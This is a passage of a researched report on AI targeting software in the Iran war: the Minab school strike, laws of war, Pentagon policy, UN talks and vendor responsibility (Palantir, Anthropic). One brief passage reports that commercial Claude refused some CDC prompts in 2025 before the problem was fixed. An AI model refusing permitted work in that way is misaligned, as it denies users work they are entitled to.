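| Iranian officials, in March | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 9 | 156 | 120 students |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | More than 150 | About 120 |
| House members' letter, October | 175 | 120 |
| Airwars, updated October 8 | At least 157 | 123 |

Airwars (2026) identified all 157 by name, reconstructing family trees from interviews and local reports. The prosecutor's list of 156 consists of 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month fetus. The UN mission seems to accept that figure, because its total for Minab and Lamerd is 178 and it counted 22 dead in Lamerd. The House letter appears to pair an early Iranian total of 175 with the later count of children. The best-supported figure is therefore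 156 or 157, which is lower than Iran's first claims. The school taught boys on the ground floor, and 73 of the 120 students on the prosecutor's list were boys, although most reports describe it as a girls' school.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the school was one of more than 30 of the same name for children from families close to the Guards or other state institutions. That may explain why it stood beside a base, but the pupils were still civilians.

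### What investigators have found

The physical evidence points to the United States. ProPublica reports that Bellingcat's open-source investigators authenticated video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. Satellite images showed at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 meters that included the school, according to the Reuters investigation *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* in The Business Standard. That pattern fits a planned attack on a whole compound better than one stray missile.

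The UN mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out a stray shot and collateral damage from the attack on the base. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

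A preliminary American military investigation also found the United States responsible, people briefed on it told The New York Times in March. They said the missile hit its intended target, which officers had chosen using the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated label for the building. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against current imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Investigators didn't yet know why nobody had done so, or whether the Defense Intelligence Agency had newer information that never reached Central Command. The label may have gone out of date partly because the agency had long given Iran's navy a lower priority than the country's missiles.

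The outdated label is well supported but not officially established. Central Command appointed an investigating officer from outside its chain of command and promised Congress the results. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, while a separate intelligence review had been held back. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings in July. Lawmakers demanded them again in October, but by late November the Pentagon still hadn't released them.

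### Did AI cause the error?

No public evidence shows that an AI model nominated the school. There is also no public evidence that pairing software caused the strike, since the weapon hit its assigned aimpoint and the mistake was in choosing that aimpoint. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined the possible role of AI models and other data programs, and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

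That assessment was early and anonymous, and later reporting has complicated it. O'Connor writes that several media reports, citing American officials, attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and "an over-reliance on AI". Over-reliance would mean that staff skipped a check because they assumed the software had made it. This could happen even if the school had been in the database for a decade and no model had ever proposed it.

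Klare goes further, writing that the school "had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision", although in the same paragraph he calls AI's role unclear. His claim may be compatible with the officials' account. If an officer asks Maven for naval facilities in southern Iran and it sorts existing records by importance, the result is an AI-generated list that will include any school recorded as part of a naval base. The software would then have repeated an old error and perhaps given the school a higher priority. Maven's logs should show whether this happened, but the Pentagon hasn't published them.

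People have made errors like the one at Minab without AI. In 1999 the CIA misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because of outdated maps. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the bombing killed three people. But the Belgrade bombing doesn't show that software made no difference in 2026, when staff had over 1,000 targets to get through in a day.

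Lewis, who researches civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from assumptions nobody checks, and that AI which merely copies current tasks "can speed up that type of error". He added that armed forces rarely ask developers for features to prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have noticed the school. The Intercept (2026) reports that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. It also reports that the Pentagon scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The House letter puts the center's staff at seven by October 2026, and says Central Command's own civilian-harm team had fallen from more than ten people to one. These teams' job included knowing where schools are. Nobody has shown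 that a larger team would have reviewed this record, but the cuts are at least as plausible a contributing cause as the software.

### Software, rules, planning and munitions

A force can strike only as many targets a day as its slowest step allows, which is why the rival explanations for high strike numbers are hard to separate. Suppose a staff finds 60 new targets a day, its rules let it approve half, and its aircraft can hit 200. (The numbers are invented.)

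- At first it strikes 30 a day.
- With looser rules that let it approve 90%, it strikes 54.
- With software that finds 600 targets a day and the old rules, 300 qualify and it strikes 200.
- With a file of 5,000 approved targets and no software, it also strikes 200, for 25 days.

A list of targets compiled before a war supports the same rate of strikes as software that finds new targets, until the list runs out. The strike rate on the first day is therefore poor evidence about the software, and the rate in later weeks is better evidence.

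Prior planning probably explains more of the opening day of the attack on Iran than AI nomination does. American officials had been developing targets there for years. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, a repost that cites The Washington Post, reports that they added hundreds of new locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. Maven could still have mattered a great deal in assigning so many targets to ships and aircraft at once, because computers are well suited to those calculations. It may also have helped find some of the new locations, but no public source gives the share it found.

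By July, according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor, Cooper had told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". The limit by then was the number of targets worth hitting, which software could not increase indefinitely. Most of the targets may have come from the old files, or Maven may have gone through everything of military value faster than anyone had planned for.

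In Gaza the vetted list ran out within days, but the bombing continued at a very high rate. According to the best reporting, AI was a large part of what replaced the list. Software alone wouldn't have been enough, because a list of 37,000 mostly junior militants is of little use to an air force whose rules forbid killing their families. Commanders made the names usable as targets by raising the number of civilian deaths they would accept, and these looser rules had far more effect with a long list than they would have had with a short one.

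The supply of munitions limited strikes in both wars. CNN reported an American intelligence estimate from December 2023 that Israel had used about 29,000 air-to-ground munitions in Gaza, 40% to 45% of them unguided. Because it had cheap bombs, the Israeli army could afford to attack men it considered unimportant. The United States fired scarcer weapons at Iran, and Stanley wanted to plan using a 90-day picture of stocks, which suggests that supply had become a worry.

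The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of access to the American rules of engagement for Iran. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether commanders accepted more risk to civilians than in earlier wars or only struck faster under similar rules. Feldstein argues that leaders confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, the demand for high numbers came before the software and would have been the same with a slower system that produced fewer targets.

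## What do the laws of war and national policy require?

No treaty on the laws of war mentions software for nominating targets or choosing weapons. An officer using the Maven Smart System has the same legal duties as one using a paper map. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out most of those duties. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. It accepts many of the core rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Israel and Iran aren't parties either, while Britain, Poland and Ukraine are.

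The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states to protect people in armed conflict, holds that the law binds the people who use a system, not the system itself. According to the ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, commanders may use software to inform a legal judgment, but a person must make that judgment.

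### Which rule applies to which step

| Rule in Additional Protocol I | Article | Step it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction: attack only fighters and military objectives | 48, 51, 52 | Nomination and validation |
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | 57(2)(a)(i) | Nomination and validation |
| Between targets offering a similar advantage, pick the one least dangerous to civilians | 57(3) | Nomination and allocation |
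| Choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimize civilian harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | Pairing |
| Proportionality: no attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Damage estimate and approval |
| Warn civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | 57(2)(c) | Between approval and attack |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | 57(2)(b) | After approval |

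### Distinction and verification

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A missile launcher usually meets the first condition by its nature, so identifying it correctly is usually enough to satisfy that condition. A barn meets it only if the enemy uses the barn for military action or plans to, which can't be determined from its shape. The timing requirement also means that a ten-year-old database entry can't establish what a building is today.

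Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a school, house or place of worship is not being used for military action. Article 50 requires them to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* long denied that customary law contained such a presumption, but a 2023 revision told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption about people applies only to "substantial doubt" remaining after an assessment.

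None of these texts gives a percentage. A commander can't look up whether a confidence score of 0.8 leaves too much doubt.

The United States interprets "military objective" more broadly than many allies. Its law of war manual includes objects that sustain a war effort, such as oil facilities whose exports fund it, while many other states require a closer link to the fighting. Allied staffs using compatible versions of Maven could therefore receive nominations for targets that are lawful under the American interpretation but not under their own.

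The definition can also apply to the software's suppliers. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* explains that technology companies are civilian objects by default, but that infrastructure an army uses can become a military objective if it passes the same two tests, so a data center running targeting software might qualify.

Attackers must do what is "feasible" to verify a target, which states generally take to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so the time available matters. In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), Captain Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, describes an enemy gun that fires from 50 kilometers away and a radar that locates the firing point. A rocket needs about a minute to get there, and validation, airspace checks and approval take at best another one or two minutes before the gun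 moves. The radar shows where the gun was when it fired, but not what surrounds it or whether it has left.

A two-minute check may be all that is feasible before striking that gun, but it would be very hard to defend for a building that had been in the files for ten years. If a force gives both targets the same few minutes because they are in the same queue, the force itself has created the time pressure on the decision about the building.

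### Choosing the weapon

The ICRC accepts that weaponeering software may help commanders choose weapons that avoid or minimize civilian harm, as Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires. But a ranked list also records which alternatives were available, so officers who use one can't say they didn't know of a safer weapon as easily as officers with printouts could. If an officer chose the first option because it was two minutes faster, and the second would have spared a farmhouse, she needs a military reason for saving the two minutes.

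The same article covers two choices that pairing software tends to leave out: which target to attack and whether to warn civilians. For example, if destroying either of two bridges would stop the same supply convoy, and one of them is in a town, planners should choose the other.

### Proportionality

When a commander weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, only a "concrete and direct" advantage counts. Software can help estimate the harm, but the commander does the weighing.

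A fixed limit on civilian casualties, like the one Israeli officers described for strikes on junior militants in Gaza, can't replace the proportionality judgment. Such a limit could be compatible with the law if commanders used it as a ceiling and still weighed each strike's expected civilian harm against its anticipated military advantage, but not if they treated any strike below it as approved. Israel maintains that its methods were lawful.

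*The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, a peer-reviewed article, traces this reliance on numbers back to the Vietnam War. It argues that the duties of constant care and precaution come first, so a force must exhaust them before and during its proportionality assessment. On that view, an officer should try to find a way to cause no deaths before asking whether five are excessive. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that protection will gradually decline if states accept probabilities in place of legal assessment.

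### After approval

Even after a strike has been approved, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. To comply, a force needs a way for new information to reach someone who can stop the weapon.

It therefore matters legally whether an approval on a target board lapses when the launcher on its card moves, and whether an analyst with a new photograph can see the cards of targets already in execution.

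### A wrong recommendation, approved in good faith

Suppose the software labels a grain auger, a long tube on a wheeled frame beside a barn, as a launcher. An officer believes the label and approves a strike that kills three farm workers.

The legality of a commander's decision depends on the information reasonably available to her at the time, not on what investigators learn later. American lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated part of northern Norway in 1944 because he feared a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him of this one because he had honestly believed the danger was real.

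Modern courts also ask whether an attacker's belief was reasonable. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It judged proportionality by what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected.

Here are three versions of what the officer did:

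- She opened the image and saw a tube on wheels. A separate report placed launcher crews nearby, and no drone could arrive before a launcher would probably have left. She made a mistake, but the attack was probably lawful.
- A drone was ten minutes away, nothing suggested that the target was about to move or fire, and she didn't ask for it. She probably breached the duty to verify, however honest she was.
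- The developers had warned her staff that the detector confuses augers with launchers at harvest time, and she approved the strike without opening the image. Many lawyers would call this reckless.

The ICRC describes someone who attacks based solely on a system's output as a "human rubber stamp". It expects attackers to consider all the information reasonably available, including the output.

That doesn't require her to redo every calculation. Commanders have always relied on analysts, radars and damage tables they couldn't check themselves. Relying on software seems reasonable when testers have tried it on the same task in similar conditions, users have been told its error rate and known weaknesses, and nothing in front of them contradicts it. The ICRC similarly recommends restricting each system to tasks and contexts in which it has been rigorously tested, retesting it after changes, and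 recording the limits of the tests for users.

An officer may have no such information. In the earlier example of a detector searching a province, only about 8% of its flags were right. An officer who knew that couldn't reasonably order a strike on a flag alone. If her headquarters had told her only that the detector classified 99% of objects correctly, she might reasonably have thought a flag was enough. Most of the fault would then lie with the people who chose which number to give her.

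Good software can also make the standard stricter. Ezekannagha writes that more accurate and accessible information changes the baseline for commanders' decisions and narrows the uncertainty that used to justify greater risks. If a commander can check for a nearby school with one click, it is hard to argue that the check wasn't feasible. The same reasoning could eventually count against a commander who ignores a reliable tool.

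### Criminal liability and state responsibility

War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. The International Criminal Court's statute covers "intentionally directing" attacks against civilians, and under Article 32 a mistake of fact is a defense if it negates the required mental state. The officer in the first version has committed no crime, and the one in the second very probably hasn't either. Whether the officer in the third has committed one depends on the court. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for attacks on civilians, but lawyers disagree about whether the International Criminal Court's statute does. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined that court. A national military court could also try the third officer for a lesser offense, such as dereliction of duty.

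Command responsibility doesn't easily fill this gap. It makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A program isn't a subordinate, and if no person had the intent needed for a crime, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

The law is harder to apply when a commander approves a list of names in bulk. If about 10% of the names are wrong, as in the sample of Lavender's names, he could believe that each man was probably a fighter and still be almost certain that a list of thousands included some civilians, without knowing which. A prosecutor could argue that he therefore knew civilians would be attacked. A defense lawyer would answer that each attack is a separate act with its own target, and that every army knows some of its intelligence is wrong. The defense argument is much weaker if officers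 spent only 20 seconds on each name than if they really checked it.

State responsibility, unlike individual criminal responsibility, does not require proof that a particular officer had a guilty mind. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, to which the United States is a party, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and owes compensation if it violates the rules. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I repeats this.

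A state may pay compensation for a mistaken strike even when no individual is held criminally responsible, as the United States did after bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew weren't responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible because officials of another agency had misinformed them. The United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families, which it described as voluntary, and $28 million for the building.

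Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaches the law if its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake. Those who think it doesn't would treat such payments as generosity. But even on that view, whether a mistake was reasonable depends on whose knowledge counts. At Minab, each officer on the day may have acted reasonably on what her screen showed. It is much harder to argue that the armed forces as a whole did everything feasible to verify the target, because the analyst's 2019 note was in their files.

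### Does decision-support software need a legal review?

When states study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires them to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't bind the United States or Israel as a treaty rule, but American policy has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974, three years before the protocol was adopted.

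Lawyers disagree about whether states must review software that only makes recommendations. The ICRC argues that software built into a weapon is part of the "means" of warfare, and that software influencing how forces use weapons is part of the "method". It maintains that states must review decision-support systems that are part of a weapon system or of the process for using one. It recommends reviewing other systems involved in decisions to use force or detain people, at least as good practice.

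The case against requiring a weapons review for decision-support software rests on the ordinary meaning of "means" and "methods" of warfare. A means is something that does damage, and a method is a way of fighting, such as a siege. Maps, radios and spreadsheets all influence how forces use weapons, and nobody submits them for review. Reviewers also consider an item's normal or expected use, and a general platform like Maven has hundreds of uses, many of them in logistics.

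The ICRC's reading is the better one for software that scores people or ranks weapons. Unlike a spreadsheet, Lavender produces a list of men to kill, and adopting it changes how an army fights more than buying a new rifle does. But the broad wording about influence needs a limit, or lawyers would have to review nearly everything a headquarters uses.

In a useful legal review of this software, unlike a review of a bomb, lawyers would ask what happens when the no-strike list is out of date, whether the default ranking favors speed over civilian safety, and how people behave after a long run of correct recommendations. The ICRC wants reviewers to take automation bias into account and to update the review whenever a change alters the system's function or effects. Since Palantir's customers can change warnings and approval steps during operations, a headquarters could make its review obsolete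 within hours. One solution is to review a range of permitted settings and require a new review for anything outside it.

### Directive 3000.09 and the 2026 memorandum

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. With some exceptions, senior officials must review such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

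Maven as officials describe it falls outside that definition because an operator selects the target. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Their automated functions may include cueing potential targets to operators and prioritizing the selected ones, which seem similar to Maven's functions. One could argue that Maven, the artillery network and a guided rocket together make up one semi-autonomous weapon system. Even if the Pentagon agreed, the system would mainly face general requirements for testing and design, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review.

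U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to weapon systems and does not require a human in the loop. It also sets no minimum time or information for a decision, so an officer who approves a recommendation in four seconds has still formally selected the target.

Congress has mostly asked for information. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees of changes to its directive on autonomous weapons, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither requirement covers software that only makes recommendations.

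Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026 calls for adopting decision-support software quickly. One of its priority projects is a network of AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to executing kill chains. The memorandum also requires officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services, and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Many testing rules are policy rather than statute, so the board could waive them and leave commanders without some of the evidence they need to rely on software reasonably. Under contracts with the "any lawful use" wording, suppliers' narrower restrictions no longer apply, so the law of war becomes a more important limit.

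### What states decided in 2026

States discuss these issues at the UN in two sets of talks. The older set concerns autonomous weapons and takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

In September, the parties agreed on a document that could lead to future rules, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays an anonymously sourced report that American and Russian diplomats revised the text heavily in the last 15 hours and deleted wording that required forces to operate AI weapons in a "predictable and reliable" way.

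In November, the treaty's review conference failed to authorize negotiations on a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that an expert group will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will then decide whether it is binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. The Swiss chair called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

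The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. If the new instrument keeps that definition, it won't apply to Maven, Gospel or Lavender as their users describe them. It could still apply where a customer removes the approval step, or where software passes targets directly to an autonomous weapon. The ICRC wants to ban the second arrangement when the weapon targets people.

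The newer talks, held in the UN General Assembly, cover decision support. In December 2025, the Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a resolution on AI in the military domain, according to the United Nations. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States, which had supported a similar text in 2024, voted no along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation objected that the resolution could lead to a global governance regime.

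The resolution set up a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States didn't attend. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that experts discussed Maven's use in Iran. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Participants reached no consensus on any proposal, and Russia opposed all binding measures.

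By early November, the UN had adopted a third annual resolution on military AI from South Korea and the Netherlands, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). Votes at that time of year are normally held in committee, and the full Assembly votes in December. General Assembly resolutions on such matters don't bind states.

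Supporters of new rules can point out that negotiations have concentrated on the wrong stage of the process. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) observes that armies now use decision-support AI mainly before any use of force, in planning, targeting and assessment. Yet the ICRC, which wants binding prohibitions on some autonomous weapons, asks for less on decision support. There it starts from existing law and offers preliminary recommendations.

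A treaty on decision support would also be difficult to draft. Wood and colleagues argue that regulators should address particular kinds of system rather than "AI" in general, since the problems of one kind often don't apply to another. A ban on AI in targeting would cover Lavender, but also a program that warns of a school beside the target. Narrower rules look more workable. They could require independent evidence before a strike on anyone a program has nominated, or make forces keep records of rejected targets. Outside inspectors would have trouble verifying compliance with either rule, because the evidence would be in classified logs.

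## Why do vendors say that users are responsible for targeting decisions?

The law of war puts its duties on commanders and states, and software companies usually place responsibility for a strike there too. In the spring of 2026, the BBC asked Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain and Europe, about the risk that Maven would suggest the wrong targets. In the interview, which MyJoyOnline reposted, Mosley said responsibility for how people use the software's output must always remain "with the military organisation". He called Maven a "support tool" and said a human always makes the final decision.

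The BBC then raised the risk that commanders short of time would order their officers to rubber-stamp Maven's recommendations. Mosley said this was a question for Palantir's military customers, because they decide who makes which decision. "That's not our role," he said. The Pentagon, citing operational security, declined to tell the BBC who would be held responsible if something went wrong.

### What the companies claim

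Palantir's executives claim a larger role for the software when they talk about its successes. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer, said people would remember the Iran campaign as the first large combat operation that AI really drove, according to Drone Wars. *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a profile by the Quaker campaign group AFSC, quotes the chief executive, Alex Karp, as saying in February 2026 that "our weapons software" was in every combat situation he knew of. If Maven made a large difference to the strikes that went well, it probably also made some difference to the ones that went badly, although taking credit for a campaign doesn't make a company liable for each strike in it.

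Palantir accepts more responsibility in writing than Mosley did. In a March letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) said that it treats its legal duties as a minimum, regularly turns down work that conflicts with its values, and keeps permanent logs of what users do so that investigators can trace misuse. It also quoted its code of conduct, which says that technology "is not ethically neutral". TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November the company was focusing on civilian protection because it expected a divided Washington. The emphasis may be new, but Palantir had already made the basic claim in the letter.

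Anthropic, whose Claude model ran inside Maven during the Iran campaign, also leaves military decisions to the military. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. His statement appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

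### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the default setting in a vendor's pairing software ranks weapons mainly by speed, and a headquarters doesn't change it. An officer picks the top option, a rocket, which destroys the targeted launcher but also kills a family in a nearby farmhouse. The next option would have taken two minutes longer and spared them.

Causal responsibility depends on whose actions made a difference. The family would probably have lived if the vendor had chosen another default, if the headquarters had changed it, or if the officer had read one more line, so all three helped cause the deaths.

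Moral responsibility also depends on what each party knew, what they could have found out and what choices they had. A vendor that had seen crews accept the software's top option nine times in ten deserves more blame than one that had no reason to expect this.

Contractual responsibility is what the vendor and the military have promised each other. They might agree that the military bears every cost, but the family of someone killed in a strike is not a party to that agreement.

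Statutes, treaties and courts determine legal responsibility, and the parties they hold responsible are not always the ones to blame.

One party's moral blame doesn't reduce another's. The vendor's carelessness didn't make the officer any less careless. So even if Mosley is right that the military is responsible, the vendor may be responsible too.

### "The military writes the rules"

Palantir's customers choose the approvals and warnings on its target board and, as Rozouvan reports, how far to automate the steps. A vendor can't easily tell whether a headquarters sends every target to a lawyer. If the headquarters stops doing so to save time, it seems unfair to blame the vendor.

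However, customers choose among settings that the vendor wrote, starting from the vendor's defaults. In a hypothetical case where 50 headquarters use the same software and 40 never change the ranking weights, the vendor has chosen the weights for those 40. The vendor also decides what an officer sees first, how many clicks it takes to reject a recommendation, and whether a warning fills the screen or appears in a corner.

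Palantir told the Electronic Frontier Foundation that several years ago, without a government mandate, it began building principles from the law of war into its defense platform to demonstrate how "thoughtful engineering choices" could support them. If the company's engineering can help an army obey the law, it can also make that harder when done badly.

A vendor can argue that a buyer adopts the defaults when it accepts the product. The Pentagon employs testers and lawyers, and it can demand different settings or refuse delivery. This argument is reasonable for a setting if the buyer can read a plain description of it, but weak for a formula the buyer can't inspect or a default whose effects only the vendor has measured.

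### "A person makes the decision"

An officer asked to approve a strike can refuse. Courts have often treated one person's free, informed decision as breaking the causal link between the result and anything someone else did earlier. On that view, a program's target recommendation is like advice the officer could have ignored.

Some critics doubt that officers' decisions are free and informed enough to give them a real veto. Representative Sara Jacobs, who sits on the House Armed Services Committee, told NBC News that AI tools fail "in subtle ways and yet operators continue to over-trust them".

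In ordinary product liability law, a user's mistake doesn't automatically excuse the manufacturer if the mistake was foreseeable. A power saw manufacturer, for example, has to expect that users' hands will slip. Similarly, after decades of research on automation bias, a vendor of targeting software has to expect that some officers will approve bad recommendations. The vendor also promotes faster decisions, which make careful checking harder. Palantir tells customers in its Target Workbench brochure that they can "reduce the total time to decision-making".

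Mosley replied that commanders act faster because Maven has made them more efficient, not because it rushes them. A vendor can't order commanders to use the time they save for checking, but it could keep the approval button inactive until an officer has opened the image, or show her how long she spent on the last 50 targets. Customers who cared about checking would have a reason to buy those features.

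Mosley also told the BBC that human approval is "the current set-up". If a customer removes the approval step, for example to defend against drone swarms, the vendor can no longer point to the person who approved the strike.

### "The vendor doesn't have the facts"

Vendors often can't see how armed forces use their products. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. The company also can't directly see how the Pentagon uses the model, according to the California court. A vendor that hasn't seen the target, the intelligence or the rules of engagement can't judge whether a strike is lawful.

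Vendors know how their products fail, and users often have no good way to find out. A developer knows which images it used to train a detector and where the detector did badly in tests. In January 2026 Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits Anthropic proposed came from its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that the company wasn't second-guessing military operations. Vendors are sometimes close to the operations too. A Maven field representative sat with American soldiers in Qatar in 2024, and Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

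The vendor can correctly reply that knowing a detector's weaknesses doesn't tell it whether a particular shape beside a barn is a grain auger. This suggests a sensible division of work, in which the vendor tests the product and warns about its weaknesses while the commander judges the target. A vendor that warned the commander's staff that the detector confuses augers with launchers at harvest time has done much of what could be expected of it. But if it knew and didn't warn them, the fact that the target was classified is no excuse.

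The public usually can't find out whether a vendor gave such a warning. Palantir told the Electronic Frontier Foundation that contracts limit how specific it can be, especially about customers in secure government work.

### "Elected governments should decide on force"

A company that could forbid particular military operations would hold power over war without answering to the public for it, because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Palantir. At a meeting in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from and that they would never have a veto over it.

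Karp reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He believes the Pentagon should have "wide license" to use AI products because America's adversaries will build them anyway (Mathews, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense'*). Karp said he would support very heavy legal constraints if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would hold back.

A company that declines to supply something isn't governing as long as the government can buy it from someone else, and Hegseth's remark about other vendors supports this point. Palantir also makes its own choices when it turns down work. Karp told Fortune that technology companies should impose their own limits on how American domestic agencies use AI. Those agencies answer to the same president and Congress as the Pentagon, so respect for elected government can't explain why he would limit them and not the Pentagon. He relies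 instead on the difference between using AI on Americans and using it on foreign enemies.

A defender of the Pentagon could reply that a vendor gains control over a military when it refuses a request and the military has no other supplier. This is a serious worry for Maven, which more than 100,000 people use. Palantir says it can replace Claude inside Maven, but replacing Maven itself would be a much bigger job. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Karp told Fortune. The military's dependence on Maven strengthens the case for legal limits on what vendors may withhold, but it also makes it harder to describe the vendor as a toolmaker with no influence over how the military fights.

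### "Armies can't depend on tools a supplier may withdraw"

An air defense crew needs its software to work when missiles are on the way, whatever the supplier thinks of the war. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, a statement on the California ruling, that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of software a mission depends on. A civilian precedent occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners then worked to fix the problem. If the military needs complete control of its tools, it seems to follow that it should also take complete responsibility for them.

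However, a limit in a contract doesn't by itself let the supplier turn the software off. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the Pentagon's usage terms, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A buyer worried that a supplier will withdraw could ask for a long notice period and a ban on changes during operations.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court extended this worry to future versions of the software. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). In other words, the lack of hidden controls in an old version does little to reassure a customer that will soon need a new one.

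The Pentagon could test each version before accepting it, though tests can miss things. But the court's reasoning applies to any supplier that keeps updating its product. Government lawyers conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models. Palantir reportedly added a function to Maven after the Minab strike, during the same year's fighting. A company that can change how targeting software works during a war keeps some control over it, and so some responsibility.

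### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, with the Pentagon using it mainly through Palantir. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, during talks about a new Pentagon platform, officials had told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

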